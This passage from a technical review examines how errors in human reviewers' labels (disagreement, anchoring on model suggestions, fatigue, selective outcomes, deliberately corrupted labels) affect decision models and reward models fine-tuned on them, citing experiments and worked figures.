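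Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these judgments to estimate where errors come from. They first counted every departure from the consensus label as an error. Their results, converted from odds to probabilities, give a typical error rate of about 18%. The rate rises to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average and 22% for a session one standard deviation worse than average. The annotator figure is based on four people. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a wrong label, or a probability of roughly 35% against 6%. That comparison is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotation patterns to identify the ambiguous items.

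The results are quite different when labels are judged by each annotator's own later verdict. Annotators rejected about 7% of their own labels, and hardly any of the variation in rejections was between items. They were also less likely to reject a label they had given to an ambiguous item. So people mostly stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences, and much of what looked like error against the consensus was variation in Plank's sense. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) supports this interpretation. Its annotators could choose several labels for an item, but in 83% of responses they chose only one, so most of them had a clear opinion, though not always the same one as their colleagues.

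More data gives the model a better estimate of how reviewers split on a type of case, but it doesn't remove this kind of disagreement, nor should it.

Differences in severity are more troublesome. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two experienced colleagues marked 30.0% and 24.7%. If a queue sends each case to one of these three people at random, the model will learn their average rate of about 40%, however many cases they label. More cases reduce the random variation from who got which case, but only more reviewers, or better-trained ones, can change the average. If the new annotator handles all the posts from one forum, severity becomes case-dependent noise, and the model learns to mark posts from that forum as stigmatising more often. Tests on annotators held out of training, discussed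 later, are one way to detect this.

Reviewers also disagree with their own earlier decisions, though usually less than they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.69 for form but only about 0.45 for meaning.

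Random changes in a reviewer's labels over time are close to symmetric noise, which more data averages out, but the changes may not be random. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, using nearly the same sequence of functions shifted by one step. This is only one reader, but errors that land on the neighbouring label are more like confusable-pair noise. Few projects would notice such errors. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported testing whether annotators agreed with themselves over time.

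### Asking about facts or about violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people who reported facts and people who applied the rule did not reach the same decisions. TypeSafe's refund example, in which the model answers a narrow factual question and ordinary code applies the rule, assumes that they would.

The researchers wrote four fictional codes, for clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in a forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content. For each code they collected 2,000 images or text snippets, and 20 crowdworkers labelled every item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, workers did not see the code and only said whether each feature was present. The researchers recorded a violation if a worker found any of the three. In the other condition,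 workers read the code, said whether the item broke it and gave their reasons.

The factual condition produced more violations for all four codes, although the two procedures should logically agree. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups of workers differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals, and on 63% of meals whose features were in dispute, but on only 3.5% of comments.

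Part of the gap could come from arithmetic, since a false alarm on any one of three features is enough to trigger a rule that covers all three. That can't be the whole explanation, because workers who were judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Telling the factual group what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes suited an office, didn't close the gap. It also made no difference whether workers gave their verdict before or after assessing the facts. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a false accusation harms someone, while a wrong description usually doesn't.

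The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the direct judgments of violation as the correct answers. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. The loss was about as large as the loss from adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For the forum comments, switching a small model's training labels to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

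This noise is case-dependent, biased towards "violation" and concentrated in borderline items, so training on more factual labels would only teach the model the harsher standard more precisely. A stricter cut-off would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but it can't recover all of it because the gap varies across items and features.

It is less clear which labels are correct. Balagopalan and colleagues leave that question open, and an organisation that wants its rule applied to the letter might prefer the factual labels. The features in their study were also rather vague. Whether a dog is "large" leaves more room for leniency than whether an email asks for a refund, so TypeSafe's division of labour may be fairly safe for questions like the one about refunds. A tick-box such as "photograph looks edited" is more like the question about the dog. If an engineer exports those ticks and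 has software reject every ticked claim, the system may be harsher than the reviewers who ticked the boxes.

### Suggestions on the screen

Reviewers increasingly see a model's proposed label and only have to confirm or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how this affects the labels in a pre-registered experiment. In it, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as plain text, as text that disclosed its AI origin, or as highlighted answers. The table shows the results for 200 quotes from New York, with suggestions from GPT-4, a 2023 model.

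| Annotators who had to choose a label | GPT-4's labels also chosen, no suggestions shown | GPT-4's labels also chosen, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions changed the content of the dataset. A majority of unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while people who had seen suggestions applied it to 19. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's average F1, a score that combines how many of its labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were identical. Assisted workers weren't faster, but most groups felt more confident. An office that introduced suggestions would therefore see confidence, agreement between reviewers and measured model accuracy go up, even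 if the labels had not improved.

Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they can't tell how many of the adopted suggestions were wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used one. In that study, 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of the figures that broke the definitions in the instructions.

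For this last group, 69% of the recorded labels mark a wrong figure as correct, well above the 50% at which copying won in the flag example. A majority vote among more workers, or more training rows of the same kind, would therefore make the wrong answer more certain. Extra labels do help with typing mistakes, because the majority is right in those cases.

The misses may have causes other than copying. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, and in one table where the suggested figure was correct for a technical reason, only 21% of workers accepted it. Many people evidently didn't understand the definitions. But a wrong suggestion gives confused reviewers the same wrong answer, whereas their answers might vary if they worked without one. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which errors were more systematic when annotators corrected a machine's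 labels than when they labelled from scratch.

The experiment also tested the effect of making rejections take extra work, as the refund office does by requiring a supervisor's agreement. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The effect was small, but it shows that an extra step can lead to more approval labels without lowering the accuracy figure a manager might be watching. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, but people who liked AI and automation accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

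Labels anchored on a model's suggestions contain case-dependent noise, because their errors follow the model's mistakes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoids this problem by showing annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own. A trial in a single inbox, covered later, used labels anchored on a model's suggestions.

### Fatigue and routine approval

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement between the students, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. Neither tweet length nor uncertainty about the language explained the decline in agreement.

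Most of the disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", with 1,448 pairwise conflicts against 420 for the next most common pair, and this confusion grew in the later batches. If fatigue was the cause, the noise it added was therefore closer to confusable-pair noise than to symmetric noise. But the study is observational, and kappa was oddly high, at 0.98, when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the longer gaps with university deadlines. The labelling tool hid the students' answers from each other, but students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may well have been sitting together, and conversation could explain some of the agreement.

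Speed was a poor indicator of label errors. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped, and they agreed just as often on the tweets they labelled quickly. Beck and colleagues likewise found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although slower workers were somewhat more accurate after controlling for other differences between people. Deleting the fastest decisions from an export would probably not make its labels much more accurate. Time limits may still affect decisions, however. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

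Approval rates in real queues can be very high. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 search warrant applications in Utah. Judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within a minute.

The judges' review times are better evidence of carelessness than their high approval rate, since police officers may apply only when they have a strong case. According to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), the correlation between the length of an application and the time a judge spent on it was extremely weak, and judges' ideology and background were associated with their approval rates. A model trained on these decisions would have at most about 2,300 examples of applications rejected on first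 submission.

Measuring how many bad cases reviewers approve requires planting some. Anthropic did this with a programming tool that asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, though they reject 39% of the longer plans the tool submits. In a test with 1,053 paid programmers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 programmers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The programmers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier.

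A decision model trained on those answers would predict about a 0.86 probability of approval for a dangerous command, however many sessions were in its training data. As with the missed violations earlier, a much lower cut-off for refusal could still pick out the dangerous commands, because users reject only 3% of ordinary requests. This assumes that the paid programmers resemble ordinary users. The cut-off also becomes less reliable if the row includes the number of earlier requests in the session, because the model could then learn that users are more lenient late in a session, which is a workflow artefact.

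### Outcomes that nobody observed

An organisation that distrusts its reviewers' decisions may prefer to train on what happened afterwards, but a decision can determine whether the outcome is observed. In bail cases, for example, a court finds out whether a defendant would miss the court date only if the judge releases that defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty.

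Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's database. The judge, who also sees how they behave in the courtroom, releases 40 of them, and 4 of those fail to return. The recorded failure rate is 10%. If all 60 detained defendants would have returned, the true rate for the whole group is 4%, and if none of them would have, it is 64%. A model trained on the recorded outcomes predicts 10% for all 100. A million more cases from the same court would make the 10% estimate very precise but would not narrow the range of 4% to 64%.

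This differs from ordinary label noise because every recorded outcome may be correct, but whether a label is missing depends on the case, and the effect on the model is similar to that of case-dependent noise. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains ranges of possible answers when the decision maker knows more than the database contains. To get a single answer, it has to assume that release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that every type of person has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable. If reviewers always turn away a certain kind of case, the data contain no outcomes for it, and giving extra weight to similar cases can't help because there are none.

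The same gap affects testing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data available for testing a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. The model then detains the riskiest of them until its release rate equals that of a stricter judge. The failure rates of the model and the stricter judge are then comparable, provided that the lenient and stricter judges received similar cases.

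Review labels can be available for cases with no recorded outcome, but a model trained on them copies the reviewers' mistakes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) includes simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where an outcome is visible only if a worker decides to follow up the call. Hiding the other outcomes reduced the performance of every method except the one that learned from the workers' decisions, because every call has a decision. A method that combined decisions with outcomes did best in all the simulations except the one that represented its known failure mode.

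Labels from a second review can also be selective. The seller appeals that Du, Li and Huang studied can correct wrongful rejections, but nobody appeals a wrongful approval, so those errors stay in the record no matter how many appeals the platform collects. Finding them would require a fresh review of a random sample of approved cases.

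## Experiments that corrupt training labels on purpose

Studies of reviewers show how often people mislabel cases, but not how much the wrong labels harm a model. To measure the harm, researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, replace a known share of the training labels with wrong ones, and test the trained model against labels they left unchanged. They then compare it with a model trained on the original labels. The difference in performance estimates the harm, though some of it may come from the random seed.

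### Nineteen fine-tunes of one small model

Khan and Misri's study most closely resembles the situation of an organisation with a small decision model. They fine-tuned Laya 19 times, including five times with corrupted labels. A language model produced all the original labels. It wrote each message to fit a given answer, such as the team that should handle a ticket, and then chose an answer for the message without seeing the intended one. Khan and Misri kept only the rows where the two answers matched.

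Before fine-tuning, Laya answered 69.4% of the 1,065 test cases correctly. Its accuracy rose to 74.3% with 143 training rows, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818.

The researchers then corrupted labels in the full training set. For confusable-pair noise, they replaced labels with the wrong option that the models trained on clean labels rated most probable, so a block of login questions was labelled as password questions. The test labels stayed clean.

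| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Decisions that differ from the clean model's | Accuracy of a word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | 7.0% | 9.5% (another clean seed) | 85.9% |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | 82.1% | 6.4% | 8.1% | 82.8% |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | 71.2% | 13.1% | 10.9% | 79.1% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | 53.8% | 24.4% | 17.7% | 66.4% |
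| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | 72.2% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 75.8% |

Before rounding, the losses were 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 points for symmetric noise and 7.4 points for confusable-pair noise. The result for 10% noise is weak evidence that this much noise is harmless, because it comes from one run and its 95% interval extends from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

All these noise rates are below the theoretical limits at which wrong labels outnumber right ones, so the losses must have other causes, such as too few rows to average out the errors. It isn't clear why confusable-pair noise did so much more damage than symmetric noise. Its wrong labels all go to one option, and that option resembles the right one. Khan and Misri didn't try sending the errors to a single unrelated option, which would have separated the two effects. They also chose the confusable options based on the clean models'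 behaviour on the test cases, so the measured gap may be slightly too large.

The word-count classifier in the last column is a much simpler model that weighs the words and short letter sequences in a message and has no earlier language training. It was 21.1 points behind Laya with 143 clean rows, but with all 2,818 the difference was too small to show which was more accurate. The gap reopened when noise was added. Laya lost about half as much accuracy as the simple classifier under symmetric noise, and nearly three quarters as much under confusable-pair noise. Earlier training seems to help a model more against scattered mistakes than against plausible ones.

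Other evidence suggests that prior knowledge matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the answers that language models were rewarded for reaching. The models were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is quite different from fine-tuning on decisions. Qwen models, which had a strong background in mathematics, still did well despite wrong answers to mathematics problems. On graph puzzles, which were rare in their earlier training, their results got worse once half the answers were wrong. Llama models, which had less mathematical training, showed the same weakness on mathematics.

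Before fine-tuning, a small decision model can probably recognise a billing question, but it can't predict that a particular office refunds cracked teapots without asking for them back. If Rahman and colleagues' result carries over, noise should do more harm to labels that depend on an organisation's own conventions, which are the labels it most needs the model to learn from.

### Lower confidence

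The models trained on clean labels were overconfident, with a mean confidence 6.6 points above their accuracy. Every model trained on noisy labels was underconfident, by 24.3 points with 40% symmetric noise. Theory predicts a shift of this kind, since a model that has fitted labels with 20% symmetric noise never gives a probability above 0.80. Khan and Misri point to a second cause, which no run separates from the first. Laya's trainer sets the temperature on a tenth of the training rows, and in the noisy runs those rows had wrong labels too.

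Calibration error can hide a shift from overconfidence to underconfidence because it ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The models trained on clean labels were overconfident, with a calibration error of 7.0%. Training with 20% confusable-pair noise made the model underconfident, but the error was similar, at 8.9%.

An office might not notice the problem if its test labels contained the same 20% symmetric noise as its training labels. A model trained on the noisy labels would match about 68% of the test labels, close to its mean confidence of 71%, so it would look well calibrated.

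### Similar accuracy, different decisions

For anyone who plans to deploy such a model, probably the most important result is that clean models trained with different seeds disagreed on about 9.5% of decisions, despite nearly equal accuracy. The model trained with 40% symmetric label noise differed from a clean one on 17.7%, so changing only the seed altered more than half as many decisions as adding the noise did.

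With 10% noise, accuracy barely changed even though 8.1% of decisions did, because 3.7% went from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The rest went from one wrong answer to another. Two clean runs with different seeds differ on more than 8.1% of decisions, so there's no sign that the noise made decisions less stable. With heavier noise, the changes were mostly for the worse. At 40%, 11.9% of decisions went from right to wrong and only 3.2% from wrong to right. The model most easily lost correct decisions where the clean model was least confident.

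Suppose an organisation corrects some old labels, retrains its model and finds that 9% of decisions have changed. It can't conclude that the corrections caused the changes, because retraining on the old labels with another seed might have changed as many. To find out, it would need to train with several seeds on each version of the labels. Accuracy also varies more between seeds than the overall figure suggests. Across Laya's seven tasks, the standard deviation between seeds was between 0.6 and 2.3 points, and two models trained with different seeds on only 564 rows scored 78.7% and 80.9% overall.

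### Fewer rows or cleaner rows

Khan and Misri also estimated how many clean rows would have given the same accuracy as each noisy set. With 20% symmetric noise, 2,818 rows were equivalent to about 1,098 clean ones, and 1,413 rows were equivalent to about 481. With 20% confusable-pair noise, 2,818 rows were equivalent to only about 455. For symmetric noise, the ratios of noisy to clean rows are 2.6 and 2.9, close to the 2.8 that Angluin and Laird's bound gives. The match may be partly luck, since the estimates rely on single runs and a fitted curve, and the bound is for yes-or-no questions.

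These results support checking labels over collecting more of them. Training on the 1,413 clean rows gave 84.8% accuracy. Training on twice as many rows gave 83.5% with 20% symmetric noise and 79.4% with confusable-pair noise. If checking a row costs about as much as labelling a new one, an office with a noisy set this size would do better to check half of it and discard the rest.

Deleting the wrong rows would work even better, if someone could find them. About 2,270 correct rows would remain, and a model trained on 2,108 clean rows scored 87.0%. Nearly all the damage therefore comes from training on the wrong rows rather than from having fewer correct ones. This may not hold in a real queue, where wrong labels tend to cluster in certain kinds of case, and deleting them could leave the model with hardly any examples of those cases.

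Khan and Misri estimated the noise in their original labels by having a language model from another family label the test cases. Its labels differed from the originals in 3.5% of cases. On questions with a choice of options, 16 of the 33 differing labels (48%) named the confusable option, compared with the 27% expected by chance. An error rate of 3.5% would cause a loss of about 0.1 points if the errors were symmetric and 1.3 points if they all named the confusable option.

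These figures probably overstate how well the model performs. The same language model wrote the training and test messages, and messages written for the same answer tend to resemble each other, so real tickets would be harder. There was one run at each noise level, and nobody tested the models trained on noisy labels on cases from another source. Khan and Misri also say that the study provides no evidence about human labels, because people's errors depend on the case in ways that neither kind of injected noise imitates.

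### Reward models with wrong preferences

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used human comparisons on a seven-step scale, from −3 for "significantly worse" through 0 for a tie to +3 for "significantly better". They corrupted the labels in two ways, either replacing a label with a step drawn at random from the whole scale or moving it one step up or down, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test on which guessing scores 0.5.

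| Share of labels corrupted | Replaced at random | Moved one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The percentage of labels replaced overstates how many preferences the noise reversed, which makes the model seem more tolerant than it is. When a label is replaced at random, three of the seven possible steps still favour the better answer, one is a tie and three favour the other answer. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of preferences and turns another 7% into ties. In comparisons with the other experiments, the fall from 0.843 to 0.757 is closer to the effect of 20% wrong labels than of 50%.

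Moving a label by one step can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. So it is not very surprising that the model could still rank answers when every label had moved. Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic and compare it to annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. But they chose the direction at random for each label, so the errors largely cancel out. They didn't test a reviewer who is always one step too harsh.

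Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The model scored 0.808 when 75% of labels had moved and 0.846 when all of them had, and it's hard to see why more corruption would help. Afsharrad and colleagues say that 25% random noise matched the clean result. At that noise level, the score fell by 0.039 on RewardBench, about as much as the unexplained difference between those two scores, and didn't fall on a second benchmark. The drop at 50% is more convincing. Accuracy fell only from 0.897 to 0.878 on safety questions, but from 0.804 to 0.619 on reasoning questions. An office that looked only at the average could miss a serious problem with one type of case.

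### Wrong examples in the prompt

An organisation can also use past decisions without training on them. For each new case, software finds similar old cases and adds them, with their labels, to the model's prompt. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tests what happens when some of those labels are wrong. It uses customer requests, legal clauses and tool choices from public datasets, and treats the datasets' own labels as correct.

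With correct labels, the examples raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points. Bodner then gave wrong labels to 30% of the pool from which the software drew the examples. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the options, and by 7.0 points, almost the whole gain, when they came from the three classes most similar to the right one. Wrong labels from similar classes lowered the accuracy of six other decision models by an average of 12.6 points (range 4.4 to 29.0). Four of the six did clearly worse than they had with no examples.

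With 10% confusable labels, Jev lost 1.8 points but still did much better than without examples. With 50%, it lost 19.3 points, compared with 10.2 when the wrong labels were spread evenly. Bodner tested these rates on only two of the datasets.

Another of his experiments separates the effect of losing correct evidence from the effect of adding false evidence, which Khan and Misri's runs can't do directly. He used 1,057 cases, each with three correctly labelled examples. Deleting examples reduced performance by 13.1 points less than giving them wrong labels, averaged over changes to one, two or three examples. Giving all the mislabelled examples the same wrong label reduced performance by 13.2 points more than using several different wrong labels. Both versions had the same number of wrong labels, so this supports the idea that confusable-pair noise does extra harm by concentrating errors,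 whether or not the options look alike.

A fine-tuned model might respond differently to wrong labels. Examples in a prompt affect only that request, and the software picks the ones most like the new case, so a few wrong labels can strongly influence the result. In training, each row slightly changes weights that are used for every case. The order of the results is still the same in both settings, with confusable errors about twice as harmful as evenly spread ones.

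Correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate. Decider Flash, a decision model from Perplexity, identified 98.9% of a set of lease clauses correctly without examples. When Bodner added three correctly labelled examples, its accuracy fell to 28.0%, but with wrong labels on the same examples it was 96.9%. The cause is unknown. It's worth testing whether correct examples help a model before blaming the labels for poor results.

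### Learning from a supervisor with habits

All the noise so far came from a random number generator. The errors of a real reviewer have causes, and a model may learn those causes along with the task. Research on weak-to-strong training tests this by using a weaker model as the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the approach at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new cases and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

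$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copies all of the supervisor's mistakes recovers none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. But on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to judge which answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three kinds of task studied, this is the closest to review work.

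The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of cases, a student that repeats none of the supervisor's mistakes can agree with it on at most 70%, so any agreement above that must include shared mistakes.

When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training row once. It must therefore have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that also applied to new cases, not just memorising individual mistakes. Stopping training when its true accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels. An office that tested the student only against the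 supervisor's labels could mistake copied errors for progress.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This may not apply to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that their students may not have already learned how small models go wrong, whereas a model trained on human writing may have learned a great deal about how people judge things. They also expect that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to match the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

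Theorists disagree about why students don't copy more. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on the student's greater capacity, on stronger regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler models) and on stopping early. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a simplified case in which the student is linear and the loss is the squared error. For one type of student, they divide the supervisor's error into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. If $A$ is the student's error after training on correct labels, then

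$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second, so it has a lower error than its supervisor only when $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is greater than $A$. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

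Two reviewers with equal error rates could differ in the same way if one makes more mistakes on cheap items and the other makes mistakes when tired. If the price is in the row, the student can represent the first reviewer's pattern and will learn it. It can't predict the second reviewer's mistakes if nothing in the row indicates the time or the reviewer. An audit that measures only each reviewer's accuracy would rate the two equally. Full fine-tuning isn't linear, so the formula won't hold exactly for a model like Laya, but the distinction probably does.

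A change in the mix of cases can make a supervisor's bias more damaging. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors trained on data in which one group was rare, such as cows photographed away from pasture. In the paper's mathematical model, the student always outperforms the supervisor if that group is equally common in the student's and supervisor's training data and the student has enough cases to learn from. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage shrinks as the difference grows. Experiments on image datasets with ten supervisor-student pairs supported the theory. Reviewers who learned their job on electronics claims and now label mostly clothing claims could cause a similar problem.

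### What injected errors leave out

The harm from label noise in a real queue depends on which cases are mislabelled, so the noise rate alone is a poor guide to it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on greenhouse-gas figures, people approved 69% of the figures that broke the official definitions. Suppose such cases make up 14.5% of a queue and every other label is right. Then 10% of the labels are wrong, and symmetric noise at that rate lowered Laya's score by 0.2 points. But a model that recognises these cases and learns their usual label, approval, gets all of them wrong, which lowers its score by 14.5 points.

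Matched comparisons suggest that real label errors are harder for models to handle than simulated ones. *NoiseBench*, a 2024 study by Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik cited by Khan and Misri, compared the two in labels for names of people, places and organisations. Real errors from experts, crowdworkers and automatic tools were considerably harder for models.

Corrupting labels on purpose also requires knowing the right answers, and researchers can get these wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined a claim that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, often because a problem had several valid solutions or because the checking software didn't recognise an answer in another format. After Zhu and Kang removed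 them, training on the remaining wrong answers gave 9% lower accuracy than training on clean data. Moderation data could easily have the same problem, because changing "remove" to "keep" may replace one defensible label with another.

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had actually made. They took 600 questions from a public dataset of database queries written by annotators and corrected 372 of them. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Five models trained on the original queries were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The training was again reinforcement learning, and 62% is a very high error rate, but an organisation could copy the design. A careful panel could relabel a sample of old cases without seeing the recorded decisions. The organisation could then train several seeds on each version and compare them on new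 cases that the panel has also judged. Errors that the panel shares with the original reviewers would remain in both versions, so the comparison would measure only the accuracy lost to mistakes that the panel can recognise.

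## Trials inside one organisation or one inbox

In the experiments with corrupted labels, researchers could score a model against answers they trusted. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own decisions seldom has such answers, so it usually tests the model on labels it held out of training. This can show that the model is useful there, for instance because it reproduces the stored decisions more cheaply than the current system. It can't normally show whether the model has learned to assess the cases or to reproduce the office's habits.

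The meaning of agreement also depends on where the labels came from. In the trials below, the labels came from the owner of an inbox, large language models, advertising experts, and later edits to lines of code.

### One person's email

Lucca (2026, *Train After You Measure*) tested whether a fine-tuned decision model could beat a much simpler classifier trained on the same email labels. The inbox's owner had labelled 722 Italian and English messages with a type (such as request, update or newsletter), an urgency level and three yes-or-no switches that determine whether an email assistant drafts a reply, creates a task or ignores the message. Lucca set aside 135 emails for testing, used between 50 and 587 of the others for training, and registered five predictions before the first fine-tuning run.

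Lucca used LoRA to train open decision models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters on all five questions together. The simpler classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, much like the word-count classifier in Khan and Misri's study. The table shows accuracy on the test emails, averaged over two seeds except in the first row.

| Training labels | Type: word counts | Type: 0.8B | Type: 4B | Switches: word counts | Switches: 0.8B | Switches: 4B |
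|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.526 | 0.533 | – | 0.756 | 0.657 |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.674 | 0.696 | 0.873 | 0.853 | 0.868 |
| 400 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.877 |
| 587 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.767 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.899 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved both decision models. Before fine-tuning, they did worse than a system that always gives the most common answer, which would score 0.585 on type and 0.827 on the switches.

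The comparison with word counts is much closer. With all 587 labels, the small decision model led by 0.7 points on message type and the larger one by 3.3. Each test email is worth 0.74 points, so these leads amount to one email and four or five emails. Lucca had predicted that the larger model would lead by at least 3 points at every size from 300 labels up. At 400 labels it led by 2.6, so the prediction failed by about half an email. The small model did best with 400 labels and then lost 4.4 points, or about six emails. Models from different seeds can differ so much that two seeds are too few to tell whether the extra labels did harm.

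On the three switches, the word-count classifier scored higher than both decision models at every training size. Trained on all the labels, it averaged 0.931, against 0.904 for the small decision model and 0.899 for the larger one, a difference of about four emails per switch. It also took less than a millisecond to answer, while the decision models took 306 and 1,681 milliseconds per question on the same free graphics card.

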